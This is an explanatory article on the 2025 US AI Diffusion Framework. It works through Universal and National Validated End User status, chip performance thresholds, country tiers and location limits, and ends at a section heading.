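# Universal and National Validated End User status under the January 2025 AI Diffusion Framework

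## US chip export licensing, the 2024 data center authorization and the three country groups

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, was a US export regulation covering advanced AI chips and the trained parameters of the most advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, released it on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it in the Federal Register two days later. Before then, exporters needed a license to send such chips to China and a few dozen other countries. The diffusion rule extended that requirement to the whole world but created several ways to export without an individual license.

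The framework offered two standing approvals to companies that wanted to run large numbers of US chips in data centers abroad. Both were forms of validated end user (VEU) status, which BIS gives to buyers it has vetted in advance. Universal status (UVEU) was open to companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close partners, and a single approval covered most of the world. National status (NVEU) was meant mainly for companies headquartered elsewhere, and each approval covered one country.

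Neither status was in force for long. On May 8, 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the Trump administration had signaled that it intended to repeal the rule. Days later the government announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. Parts of the rule's text stayed in the regulations for more than a year. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, checked on August 26, 2026, still has the guidelines for companies holding either status.

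### Export licenses and buyers approved in advance

An export license is a government permit for a particular sale. The exporter applies to BIS, stating what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what use. BIS issues the governing rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. A sale from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") or a handover within a single foreign country (an "in-country transfer") can also need a US license. The EAR also cover many foreign-made goods produced with US technology or equipment, which is why they apply to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

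Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination and the people involved. Each sensitive item has a classification number, which is 3A090 for the chips relevant here and 4A090 for circuit boards and computers that contain them. Some shipments that would otherwise need a license qualify for a "license exception", a standing permission that an exporter can use by meeting its conditions. Where no exception applies, the exporter must apply for a license, and BIS publishes in advance how it will review applications. Under a presumption of approval, BIS normally grants the license unless it finds a problem. Under a presumption of denial it normally refuses, and under a policy of denial it almost always refuses.

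Under validated end user status, BIS vets a buyer once instead of reviewing each shipment, and lists the company's name, its approved sites and the items it may receive. An exporter can then ship without a license as long as the shipment matches the buyer's entry, as the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) explained. This considerably reduces licensing work for a data center, which receives equipment from several suppliers over months. In its press release on the 2024 program, BIS said that the data center meets demanding requirements up front, and exporters then ship under one general authorization instead of many individual licenses. A refusal has little legal effect on the applicant, since it creates no new license requirement and exporters can still apply for ordinary licenses.

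By 2024, BIS had already used validated end user status for years for selected sites in China and India. The holders included chip equipment makers and an aircraft parts plant.

### Measuring chips: TPP and the H100-equivalent

BIS states its limits in total processing performance, or TPP, a measure of a chip's computing power. The technical notes to classification 3A090 define it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

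MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural network computation consists mostly of these operations. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry's data sheets usually count each one as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles, so at the same speed, a chip working with longer, more precise numbers has a higher TPP. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS disregards the doubled speed that manufacturers often also quote for data full of zeros, which some chips can skip.

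Most people use Nvidia's H100 as the yardstick. Spheron, a cloud company that rents out such chips, lists the main data center version at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so multiplying it by 8 bits gives 15,832 TPP. Dividing any limit in the diffusion rule by 15,832 converts it into H100-equivalents. The H100 also comes as a slower plug-in card rated at 1,513 trillion operations per second, or 12,104 TPP, and the same cap would equal almost a third more of those cards.

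The diffusion rule applied to chips that met the limits of 3A090.a, and to boards and computers containing them under 4A090.a. A chip met those limits if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its "performance density", roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters, was at least 5.92. The second test covers small but efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. An H100's TPP is more than three times the first limit. Nvidia's H20 meets neither test and, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out, did not count toward any cap.

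### The data center authorization of October 2024

Controls on these chips began in October 2022, with China as the main target. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to more countries the agency considered risky, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS presumed approval unless the destination was Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. Exporters still had to file paperwork and wait for each order, however, and companies planning large data centers in the Gulf wanted a more predictable process.

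BIS responded on October 2, 2024 with the Data Center VEU authorization. Under *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a data center could apply if it was in a country where the advanced chips needed a license, unless that country was under a US arms embargo. A data center in Poland did not need the authorization, because H100s could be shipped there without a license at that time.

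The application was long. It had to include:

- the data center's current and potential customers, unless a law forbade disclosure;
- any business with organizations on US restricted-party and sanctions lists;
- the physical and electronic security of every site, and the rules on which employees could get in;
- an information security plan, with an estimate of how much computing power each use would take and, for a cloud provider, how it controlled customers' access;
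- the network's design and service providers, and a plan for keeping prohibited technology and vendors out of the supply chain;
- the company's export control training and compliance procedures.

The End-User Review Committee, which includes the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, judged the application. It looked at the company's record under US export controls, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion of computing power, its relationships with US and foreign companies and its willingness to allow inspections by US officials. It also considered how good the host country's own export controls were and whether its government had given the United States assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. BIS told interested companies that their national governments would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments to make such assurances, so even a company that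 met the other criteria depended on its government to act.

Approval came as a letter that listed the permitted items and set conditions based on the risk. BIS said these could include security measures, a ban on access by people working for entities or countries of concern, inspections, and a promise not to supply such entities with computing power above set thresholds. Twice a year, the holder had to report its chip inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, how it was using the computing power, and who its customers were and what they used the computing power for. BIS could examine the records on request, including on site.

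The 2024 rule set no general ceiling on the number of chips per company or per country. An approved data center could in principle install as many as its authorization letter allowed. BIS does not seem to have expected many license applications, since its paperwork estimate assumed the change would result in ten. There appears to be no public record of any company receiving the status in the fifteen weeks before BIS replaced it.

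### What changed in January 2025

Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from particular countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) instead addressed large numbers of chips going anywhere, because training the most advanced AI models takes large clusters. BIS also cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. The rule therefore required a license for every destination, which would let BIS see where the chips were going and attach conditions.

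The license requirement formally applied to sales in Canada as well as in Kazakhstan, but BIS removed most of its effect for trusted buyers through exceptions. Most of the rule's substance is therefore in its exceptions and approvals. The rule also controlled model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Under a new classification, 4E091, the rule required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. BIS did not control published weights or the weights of closed models no more capable than the best published model.

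The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15, which was also the deadline for public comments. Companies could use the new exceptions and approvals from January 13. Three security paragraphs in the guidelines for validated end users (paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748) had a compliance date of January 15, 2026. Chips already on their way under the old rules on May 15 could still be delivered until June 16.

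### Three country groups and the headquarters test

BIS sorted countries into three groups. Most commentators call them Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, although the regulation used lists.

The allied group consisted of the places listed in paragraph (a) of Supplement No. 5 to Part 740: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. BIS's criteria were that the government had taken measures against diversion of advanced technology and that firms in the local economy would use advanced AI to further the shared security interests of the United States and its partners.

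The embargoed group was Macau and Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. D:5 includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS did not change its strict policy toward these places.

All other countries fell into the middle group. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), noted that this group included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also included several NATO members, among them Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states. CSIS inferred that the allied list was unofficially limited to countries whose export controls and enforcement closely matched those of the United States. That is plausible and fits the first of BIS's own criteria, but BIS did not publish country-by-country reasons.

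How BIS treated a chip sale depended on the destination's country group and on where the buyer and its ultimate parent company were headquartered. For a data center in Frankfurt, a German company could buy covered chips without a license, under an exception. An Emirati company's subsidiary in the same city could not use that exception and needed a license or some other authorization. A Chinese company's subsidiary there faced a presumption of denial, as it would have for a data center in Shanghai.

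A company generally had to be both located and headquartered in allied countries to get allied treatment for chips, while having either its location or its headquarters in an embargoed country was enough for embargoed treatment. The headquarters test for Chinese and other embargoed owners dated from October 2023. The framework extended the use of headquarters to divide companies that Washington did not regard as adversaries.

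The two criteria sometimes conflicted, and the regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), did not always resolve the conflict. If an American company without Universal status wanted a license for chips in Malaysia, one paragraph of the review policy presumed approval for companies headquartered in the allied group, with no mention of quantity. The next presumed approval for shipments to a middle-group country only up to that country's cap. The questions and answers in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* clarify that chips licensed to any company without one of the two statuses counted against the host country's cap. It is less clear whether the American company would have been refused a license once the cap was full. BIS's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for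 the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), suggests it would have been, since it describes denial after the cap without distinguishing between buyers.

### Buying chips without either status

Most buyers would not have needed Universal or National status. The table gives the main limits for these buyers in H100-equivalents, counting each H100 as 15,832 TPP.

| Limit | TPP in the rule | H100-equivalents |
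|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception: shipment size that called for advance notice to BIS | 3,200,000 | about 200 |
| Small-order exception: yearly total for one buyer | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Allied exception: cumulative total at which BIS had to receive the buyer's certification | 253,000,000 | about 16,000 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 |
| National cap after the largest possible increase | 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 |

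License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let companies both located and headquartered in the allied group buy covered chips in any quantity. The buyer had to sign a one-time certification that it would not pass the chips to companies located or headquartered outside the group without BIS's permission. It also had to promise not to rent such companies computing power to train a model whose weights were controlled. The exporter had to send this certification to BIS only for large buyers, starting at 253 million TPP. The White House therefore slightly oversimplified when it wrote in its fact sheet that no restrictions applied to chip sales to the 18 partners.

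License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) was for small purchases anywhere outside the embargoed group, provided that the buyer had no headquarters or ultimate parent there either. The White House said it covered orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most used for AI). It expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. The limit applied to everything a buyer received from all suppliers in a calendar year, not to each order. The regulation defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

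Buyers had to get the chips directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The buyer certified that it was within the limit, and the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. These purchases did not count toward the national cap. A company that bought the maximum under the exception from 2025 through 2027 could have acquired about 5,100 H100-equivalents.

**Larger orders in the middle group.** Above the small-order limit, a buyer without either status needed an ordinary license, which counted toward a national cap. BIS presumed approval until the licenses for a country totaled 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, and then applied a policy of denial. The rule gives the cap only in TPP. The White House and most press coverage used the rounded figure of 50,000 GPUs. CSIS's conversion is 49,901, which differs by two chips from the one in the table.

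An applicant had to attach a purchase order or a similarly firm contract, and a license normally lapsed after one year. Both conditions would have made it harder for traders to reserve a share of a country's cap for sales they had not yet made. BIS promised running totals on a public web page. It gave two dates for the start of the count, January 13 (the effective date) in the preamble to the rule and January 1 on the web page.

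A government that gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent, to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The White House described these arrangements as aligning the country's export control, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. Countries that reached such an arrangement were to be listed in paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations checked on July 28, 2025, lists no country under that paragraph's heading.

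Two further exceptions allowed ordinary trade to continue. The exception for chip manufacturing covered private companies that developed, produced or stored the chips, as long as they did not use them to train AI models. The exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers became available in every country outside the embargoed group.

BIS reasoned that the national cap would let countries in the middle group develop any model short of the frontier. CSIS objected that the allowance would shrink in practice. By its conversion, 50,000 H100s' worth of TPP equaled about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or about 13,200 of the GB300s that were to follow. But the computing power is the same in each case, and only the number of chips falls. A stronger version of the objection is that the cap stayed fixed through 2027 while everyone else's clusters grew.

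CSIS expected buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia to gain from the framework, since they had needed a license for every purchase and could now use the small-order exception. It expected Malaysia to lose most. CSIS used figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which projected that Malaysian data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. An H100 draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, so the chips allowed under the whole national cap would use about 70 megawatts. Anything much beyond that had to come through companies with Universal or National status, whose chips did not count against the cap.

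### One authorization becomes two

The regulation uses "Validated" throughout, but the White House wrote "Universal Verified End User" and "National Verified End User" in its fact sheet, and Rhodium Group also wrote "Verified". There was no separate "verified" program.

BIS wrote in the rule that it was "bifurcating" the 2024 authorization but did not explain why. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* says the split was meant to better reflect that one company may own a data center, another the chips, and a third may run or guard the site. BIS did discuss such arrangements, but to clarify that the owner of the chips should apply and that a separate operator needed its own approval. Those instructions were the same for Universal and National applicants, so they cannot explain why there were two kinds of authorization.

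The headquarters test is a better explanation, though this is an inference. The 2024 authorization worked country by country and relied on each host government's assurances. That was manageable while only exports to some countries needed licenses. Once licenses were required worldwide, an American cloud company with data centers in twenty middle-group countries would have needed twenty approvals, and BIS wanted US and allied firms to build abroad. Universal status gave those firms a single approval, with limits set as shares of their own total computing power. National status kept the country-by-country design and, according to BIS, added a cap on quantity, which the 2024 program lacked.

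## The Universal tier, worked through for a US cloud company

A hypothetical US cloud company owns computing power equal to one million H100s and wants to serve customers from new data centers in Malaysia, Poland and India. It could build in Germany or Japan without Universal status, because License Exception AIA already let companies from the allied group buy chips for use there. But Malaysia, Poland and India were in the middle group, where it would need a license for anything above the small-order limit, and every licensed chip would use up part of the host country's cap. Universal status removed both constraints.

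Host countries had a reason to welcome Universal holders. Rhodium Group pointed out that a middle-group country could get around its own cap by working with a cloud provider that Washington had vetted.

### Who could apply and what one approval covered

Under section 748.15 of the EAR, BIS required a Universal holder to have its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the allied group. The "or" may have been a drafting slip. Read literally, it let a London company with an Emirati parent qualify, although License Exception AIA would not have let the same company buy chips for a data center in London. The BIS questions and answers mention only the company's own headquarters, which doesn't settle the matter. The American company in this example qualified on either reading.

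One approval covered data centers anywhere outside the embargoed group. The holder could receive chips, networking equipment, and any other item on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of sensitive goods, that needed a license for the destination and was necessary for a data center. BIS excluded military items in the "600 series" and anything it controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons.

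The holder could use the equipment only in its own facilities, and needed separate BIS approval to move it anywhere other than another of its authorized sites. It could therefore rent out computing time from a data center in Malaysia but not sell the servers to a Malaysian customer. The EAR's general bans on certain end uses, such as weapons of mass destruction, still applied.

A note in section 748.15 still described validated end user authorizations as country-specific. That fit the older program for China and India as well as National status, but it can't have been meant for Universal holders. *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), a bulletin to exporters, described Universal status as a single authorization to build data centers around the world.

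### The application, step by step

The American company was the applicant because it owned the chips, even if it rented a data hall in Warsaw from a Polish landlord and hired a local security firm. If it could not certify compliance with every guideline itself, it had to name the other companies involved and supply their signed certifications.

The requirement that a separate operator hold its own status was harder to meet. A Polish operator could not get Universal status because Poland was in the middle group. So the American company could rent Polish floor space and hire Polish guards, but under its Universal status it could not let a Polish partner run the chips.

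A company applied by sending BIS's Office of Exporter Services in Washington a request for an advisory opinion, listing the items it wanted and their classification numbers. An exporter could also apply on the buyer's behalf, and the US government could nominate a company, which was free to decline.

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists the required information, much of which carried over from the 2024 program. Every applicant also had to describe its ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures, and any relationship with a government or military. A person with authority to bind the company had to sign a letter accepting the program's conditions, including on-site reviews by US officials.

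BIS required National applicants, but not Universal ones, to list their current and potential customers and to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country. The verification requirement was new in 2025, and BIS suggested using ping times, meaning the time a signal takes to travel between the equipment and a secure server nearby. A company with permission to operate in most of the world had less need to prove that its chips had stayed in one country. The customer list exemption mattered more commercially, since a large cloud provider may have a very long list and good reasons to keep it private.

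The company also had to certify that it would follow the guidelines in Supplement No. 10, which cover security standards, ownership, reporting and the location limits.

The application then went to the End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* sets out the committee's procedure, which dates from 2007. Approval takes a unanimous vote, so any one department could hold up an application, but removing an approved company takes only a majority. An agency that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to the interagency Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which also hears disputes about ordinary licenses.

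The committee has 30 calendar days to decide. The count starts once all the agencies have the complete application and pauses while the committee waits for more information from the applicant. Under section 748.15, Universal applications were instead to be decided within 30 days of receipt, though only "as appropriate". Neither deadline was much of a guarantee, because an agency with doubts could always request more information.

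The committee was supposed to consider the export controls of the destination country, a criterion that suited Universal status badly because an applicant might not yet know all its destinations. In return for the long list of guidelines, BIS assured Universal applicants that it could not set any condition for the original approval beyond those in Supplement No. 10. National applicants had no such assurance and could face extra requirements depending on the location.

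A successful applicant received a letter, and BIS would add its name to the public list in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748. In the meantime, the holder could show the letter to suppliers. It could also ask BIS to list a corporate address instead of the data center's location. Each exporter then had to obtain a certification from the holder, tell it in writing what was being shipped under the authorization, and enter the code C76 in the electronic export filing. According to the bulletin on the new codes, the holder, not the exporter, was responsible for staying within the location limits, so a server manufacturer shipping to Malaysia did not have to know how many chips its customer owned in Virginia.

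### The location limits in numbers

Under paragraph 6 of Supplement No. 10, a Universal holder could place at most 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any single country outside it. A holder headquartered in the United States was also limited to placing 50% outside the United States. All three limits were measured in TPP, so a newer chip used up more of the allowance than an older one.

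The table applies them to the American company and to a French company of the same size.

| Where the chips are | US company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents | French company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Home country | at least 500,000 | no minimum |
| Allied group, home country included | at least 750,000 | at least 750,000 |
| Allied countries other than home | at most 500,000 | at most 1,000,000 |
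| Middle group, all countries together | at most 250,000 | at most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | at most 70,000 | at most 70,000 |

The 25% allowed in the middle group counts toward the 50% that the American company may place abroad. If it put 250,000 H100-equivalents in the middle group, it could place only another 250,000 in allied countries. Using the whole 25% would take at least four middle-group countries, because three at the limit of 70,000 each would hold only 210,000. The company might put 70,000 each in Malaysia, Poland and India and the remaining 40,000 in Brazil.

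Seventy thousand H100s come to about 1.11 billion TPP, or 1.4 times the entire national cap for buyers without either status. One large American cloud company could therefore have brought more computing power into Malaysia than all the licensed buyers there combined. The limits applied to each holder separately, so four companies of this size could have placed 280,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia between them.

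The French company had to keep three quarters of its computing power in the allied group, but none of it had to be in France. Only American holders had to keep a minimum share in their own country. The French company could have put 750,000 H100-equivalents in Texas, or all one million in Spain.

An American company without Universal status faced no 50% limit, because License Exception AIA had no condition about how much the buyer kept at home. An American company that wanted to build heavily in Norway and Japan and had little interest in the middle group would therefore have accepted a new restriction by applying for Universal status.

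A company at its ceiling in one country can add chips there only if its total fleet grows in proportion. If it has 70,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia out of a million in total, adding 10,000 there would require a total fleet of about 1,143,000, so it would need to add nearly 133,000 elsewhere.

Small companies gained little from Universal status. Seven percent of a fleet of 20,000 H100-equivalents is 1,400, less than the roughly 1,700 that the small-order exception allowed a buyer each year without an application. The two amounts are equal for a fleet of a little over 24,000.

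### Chips owned, transferred and installed

BIS measured the total by adding up the TPP of advanced chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". The limits apply to what the holder may "transfer or install" outside the allied group or the United States. Neither phrase deals directly with rented chips, and big cloud companies rent a good deal of computing power from other providers.

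Suppose the American company owns 600,000 of its million H100-equivalents and rents the other 400,000 from a specialist provider in the United States. Its total under paragraph 6 is 600,000, so the ceiling for the middle group falls from 250,000 to 150,000, and for one country from 70,000 to 42,000, even though the chips' locations and users are the same. A company that moved chips into a separate financing vehicle and leased them back could lose part of its allowance in the same way, if the vehicle was neither its parent nor its subsidiary.

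The rule is less clear about rented chips abroad. If the American company rents 30,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia from another firm, one reading is that they don't count, because the limit covers a share of "its" computing power and BIS defined that power by ownership. On another reading, the company has installed them there, so they count against its limit of 42,000. The first reading follows the words more closely, and it would not have opened much of a loophole. The other firm owned the chips and would have needed its own authorization to bring them to Malaysia, so they would have fallen under that firm's limits or the national cap. If the American company also ran the chips, it would have been the operator and needed Universal status, which it had.

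The definition of the group covers parents and subsidiaries but does not mention sister companies, so a corporate group could change its total by choosing which of its companies applied. The 50% limit covers only "U.S.-headquartered" holders. An American group that applied through a subsidiary headquartered in Ireland might have argued that the limit did not apply, even though the parent's chips in Virginia would have counted in the total. The committee would probably have rejected this argument, but paragraph 6 contains no explicit rule against it.

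Timing mattered most for fast-growing companies. BIS tied the 50% limit to the semi-annual reporting dates, February 1 and August 1. The sentence that sets the 25% and 7% limits does not include those dates.

If the American company has 500,000 of its 1,000,000 H100-equivalents abroad on February 1, it is exactly at the 50% limit. In March it installs another 100,000 in Norway, which raises the foreign share to 54.5% (600,000 out of 1,100,000). In July it installs 100,000 in Ohio, which brings the share back to 50% by August 1, so the company meets the limit on both dates.

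The same sequence in Malaysia could have been a violation. The company starts with 70,000 out of a million there, adds 7,000 in March, and reaches 7.6%. By August it has added 93,000 at home and is back at 7%. Without a measurement date, the natural reading is that it broke the limit in March. It could avoid the problem by building at home first, but data centers seldom open in the order that would be best for compliance.

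A country's share can also rise because the fleet shrinks. If the company retires 200,000 old chips in Ohio, its 70,000 in Malaysia become 8.75% of the total, although it has transferred and installed nothing. Since the rule's verbs are "transfer" and "install", the company seems to have done nothing wrong until it ships more chips to Malaysia. Chips count toward the total once the company owns them, so those waiting in an American warehouse for a power connection would have increased the foreign allowance. Chips in a Malaysian warehouse would have used some of it, since the company had already transferred them.

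### Notice before moving chips or building

With Universal status, the company did not need permission for each new country, but it did have to notify BIS. Paragraph 5 of Supplement No. 10 required 60 days' notice before a holder used its status to move chips from one country to another. The same notice period applied to plans to build or equip a data center in a country the holder had not mentioned in an earlier notice.

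BIS kept the right to respond by requiring a license for the transfer or setting further conditions for entering the country, so the promise of no extra conditions covered only the original approval. In practice, if BIS did nothing within the 60 days, the company could go ahead.

Under Section 748.15, by contrast, a holder building a data center in a new location had to notify BIS 180 days before any shipment to it and give the address. The two rules can be reconciled, because one applies to a new country or a move between countries and the other to a new site, even in a country where the holder already operated. But they overlap, and BIS did not explain how they fit together.

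A careful company would have followed the longer notice period. If it leased a finished hall in Malaysia and wanted the first chips there on September 1, it had to send the notice by March 5. The wait would hardly have affected a company putting up its own building, since construction usually takes longer than six months. It would have been a real problem for a company that rented ready space to meet sudden demand.

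### The case for the limits

The White House made the official case in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the rule. The administration considered it essential not to offshore AI technology and wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". Universal status was meant to let responsible companies expand quickly abroad "while keeping frontier training at home". The administration put the 7% allowance at "hundreds of thousands of chips". A company would need a fleet well above one million H100-equivalents to be allowed that many in a single country, but the allowances for several countries together easily reached that total.

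In the rule's preamble, BIS wrote that advanced models could bring large economic and social benefits in the hands of validated entities working under secure conditions. It also warned that they could help people without expertise develop weapons. The location limits were an attempt to spread the benefits abroad without moving the largest clusters there.

RAND researcher Lennart Heim published an explanation of the framework the day after its release. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance* reproduces the opening. Heim describes three aims that seem to compete: keeping the United States and its partners in the lead, managing security risks, and letting useful AI spread. He says the framework tries to reconcile them by using computing power as leverage, and that it gives computing providers from the allied group a leading role in supplying the rest of the world.

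Paragraph 6 fits that account well. Advanced chips are physical objects that a government can count, and few companies supply them. If most of the chips belong to American and allied cloud companies, and those companies must keep at least three quarters of them in the allied group, the clusters big enough to train the most advanced models will mostly be there too. Customers in Kuala Lumpur or Warsaw can still use AI services from a local data center, which needs far fewer chips than frontier training.

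Another guideline already barred holders from training models with controlled weights outside the allied group without permission. BIS probably set the limits as well because a ban works only as long as whoever controls the site obeys it. A later owner, or a host government that took control of the site, could ignore it. BIS evidently considered this risk, because the security guidelines require holders to have procedures against the seizure of chips. The limits reduce how much computing power could be seized in a country by restricting how much can be built there.

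### The objections of Oracle, Microsoft and Nvidia

Microsoft's objection addressed the location limits most directly. In a blog post on February 27, 2025, its president, Brad Smith, complained that the rule restricted American companies' ability to build AI data centers in friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, Israel and India. He argued that customers there would worry about getting enough American computing power and would look to China. Smith asked the new administration to drop the numerical limits and keep the security standards.

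How much of a shortage the limits would have caused depends on the country. For Poland or Switzerland, 70,000 H100-equivalents from each large cloud company looks ample for several years. But SemiAnalysis's projection for 2027 implied that Malaysia would have enough suitable capacity for about 1.2 million H100s. To fill it, Universal holders, each limited to 7% of its fleet per country, would have needed a combined fleet of around 17 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft's complaint was right about hubs like Malaysia but overstated for most of the other countries on Smith's list.

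Smith's alternative raises a more basic disagreement about whether good security is enough. If it is, a well-protected data center in Malaysia is no more dangerous than one in Ohio, and the numerical limits only cost money. The administration's position makes sense only if the host government is part of the risk. Guards and encryption protect against thieves, but they do much less against a state that changes its policy or demands access. That worry is reasonable for some middle-group governments and much weaker for NATO members such as Poland, but the 7% limit applied to all of them alike.

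The 50% limit was probably the least restrictive for the largest companies. Microsoft said in January 2025 that more than half of its planned $80 billion of spending on AI data centers that fiscal year would be in the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) noted that most AI computing power was already there, so the limits still allowed large investment abroad while adding an incentive to build at home. Spending does not measure TPP, but Microsoft's plan is consistent with Carnegie's observation.

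In early January 2025, before the rule came out, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck warned on the company's blog that it would be among the most destructive regulations ever to hit the US technology industry and would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Smaller cloud companies had particular reason to worry about the percentage limits. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could place 7,000 in Malaysia, while a rival with a million could place 70,000. A company that relied more on foreign data centers would also reach the limits sooner.

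SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, subtitled "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears", similarly named Microsoft, Google and Amazon as the trusted American companies for which the rule arguably made foreign expansion easier. The charge of capture doesn't fit well with Microsoft's campaign against the limits a few weeks later, but the arithmetic did favor the companies that already owned the most chips.

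Nvidia objected to the rule as a whole. On the day of its release, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called it misguided and said it would control technology already found in gaming computers without making the United States safer. However, the exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers applied everywhere outside the embargoed group, according to the text in AGORA. Nvidia also had a clear commercial interest, since a cloud company that had to delay building in Malaysia until it had built more in Ohio might buy fewer chips, or buy them later.

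All three companies sold chips or computing power and had money at stake. Anthropic, which develops AI models, took the opposite side in a submission on the rule. It argued that American leadership in AI depends on maintaining an advantage in computing power, and that the framework could extend that lead by keeping powerful AI infrastructure out of China's reach. Anthropic also had interests, but it did not export chips, so limits on where a cloud company could put them would have cost it less.

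The argument about China depends on whether Chinese suppliers could have filled the orders that American companies had to turn down. If they could not, a Malaysian customer would have waited or rented computing power elsewhere, and the United States would have lost some revenue but little influence. If they could, every data center held back by the 7% limit gave Huawei a chance to win the business. The limits were permanent percentages, and the rule had no provision for loosening them as Chinese production grew. Rhodium Group made a similar criticism, writing that the ratios and caps defied market logic in some cases and risked becoming obsolete.

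The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, supported the framework's main security aims but urged policymakers to match any revision to the government's capacity to enforce it. Universal status would have tested that capacity because BIS would have had to check each company's own account of its chips in dozens of countries, including rented and retired chips, whose treatment paragraph 6 left unclear.

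## The National tier, worked through for a company headquartered in Poland

A hypothetical cloud company in Warsaw, with Polish owners, wanted to run 100,000 H100s in Poland by the end of 2026 and later open a second data center in Czechia. Poland was in the middle group, so the company could not get Universal status, however good its security was. National status was its only realistic way to buy that many chips.

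### Who could apply

Under section 748.15, BIS accepted applications from companies that were located or headquartered, or had their ultimate parent, in Country Groups A, B or D:1 to D:4, excluding Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. In the preamble, BIS described this more simply as all destinations worldwide outside the embargoed group. Read literally, the word "located" would have let a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary apply, though the ownership checks on every applicant would almost certainly have stopped it.

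Published accounts differ on whether a company from the allied group could choose National status. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) described it as the status for middle-tier countries. The White House wrote that companies headquartered anywhere outside the countries of concern could apply, which would include American ones.

The regulation supports the White House's reading. Country Groups A and B include allied countries such as Germany and Japan, and BIS did not carve them out as it did Macau. Paragraph 12 of Supplement No. 10 makes companies headquartered in the allied group eligible for validated status if they meet the guidelines, and it does not specify which kind. The rule on operators also supports this reading. If a Polish company owned the chips and an American company ran them, the American company needed its own National authorization, which it could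 hardly have obtained if only middle-group companies were eligible.

The choice between Universal and National status could have mattered a good deal to a smaller American company. A provider with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have placed 7,000 of them in Poland under Universal status. Under National status, its ceiling there would have been about 40,000 in early 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, with no minimum share at home, because the percentage limits bound only Universal holders. In exchange, it would have needed a new approval for every country and would have had to give BIS its customer list. National status would have answered much of the smaller cloud companies' complaint about the percentages. The largest companies could not have used it to escape the 7% limit, because a company with both statuses would still have been a Universal holder, and the limit covered everything a Universal holder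 installed abroad.

### One approval for each country

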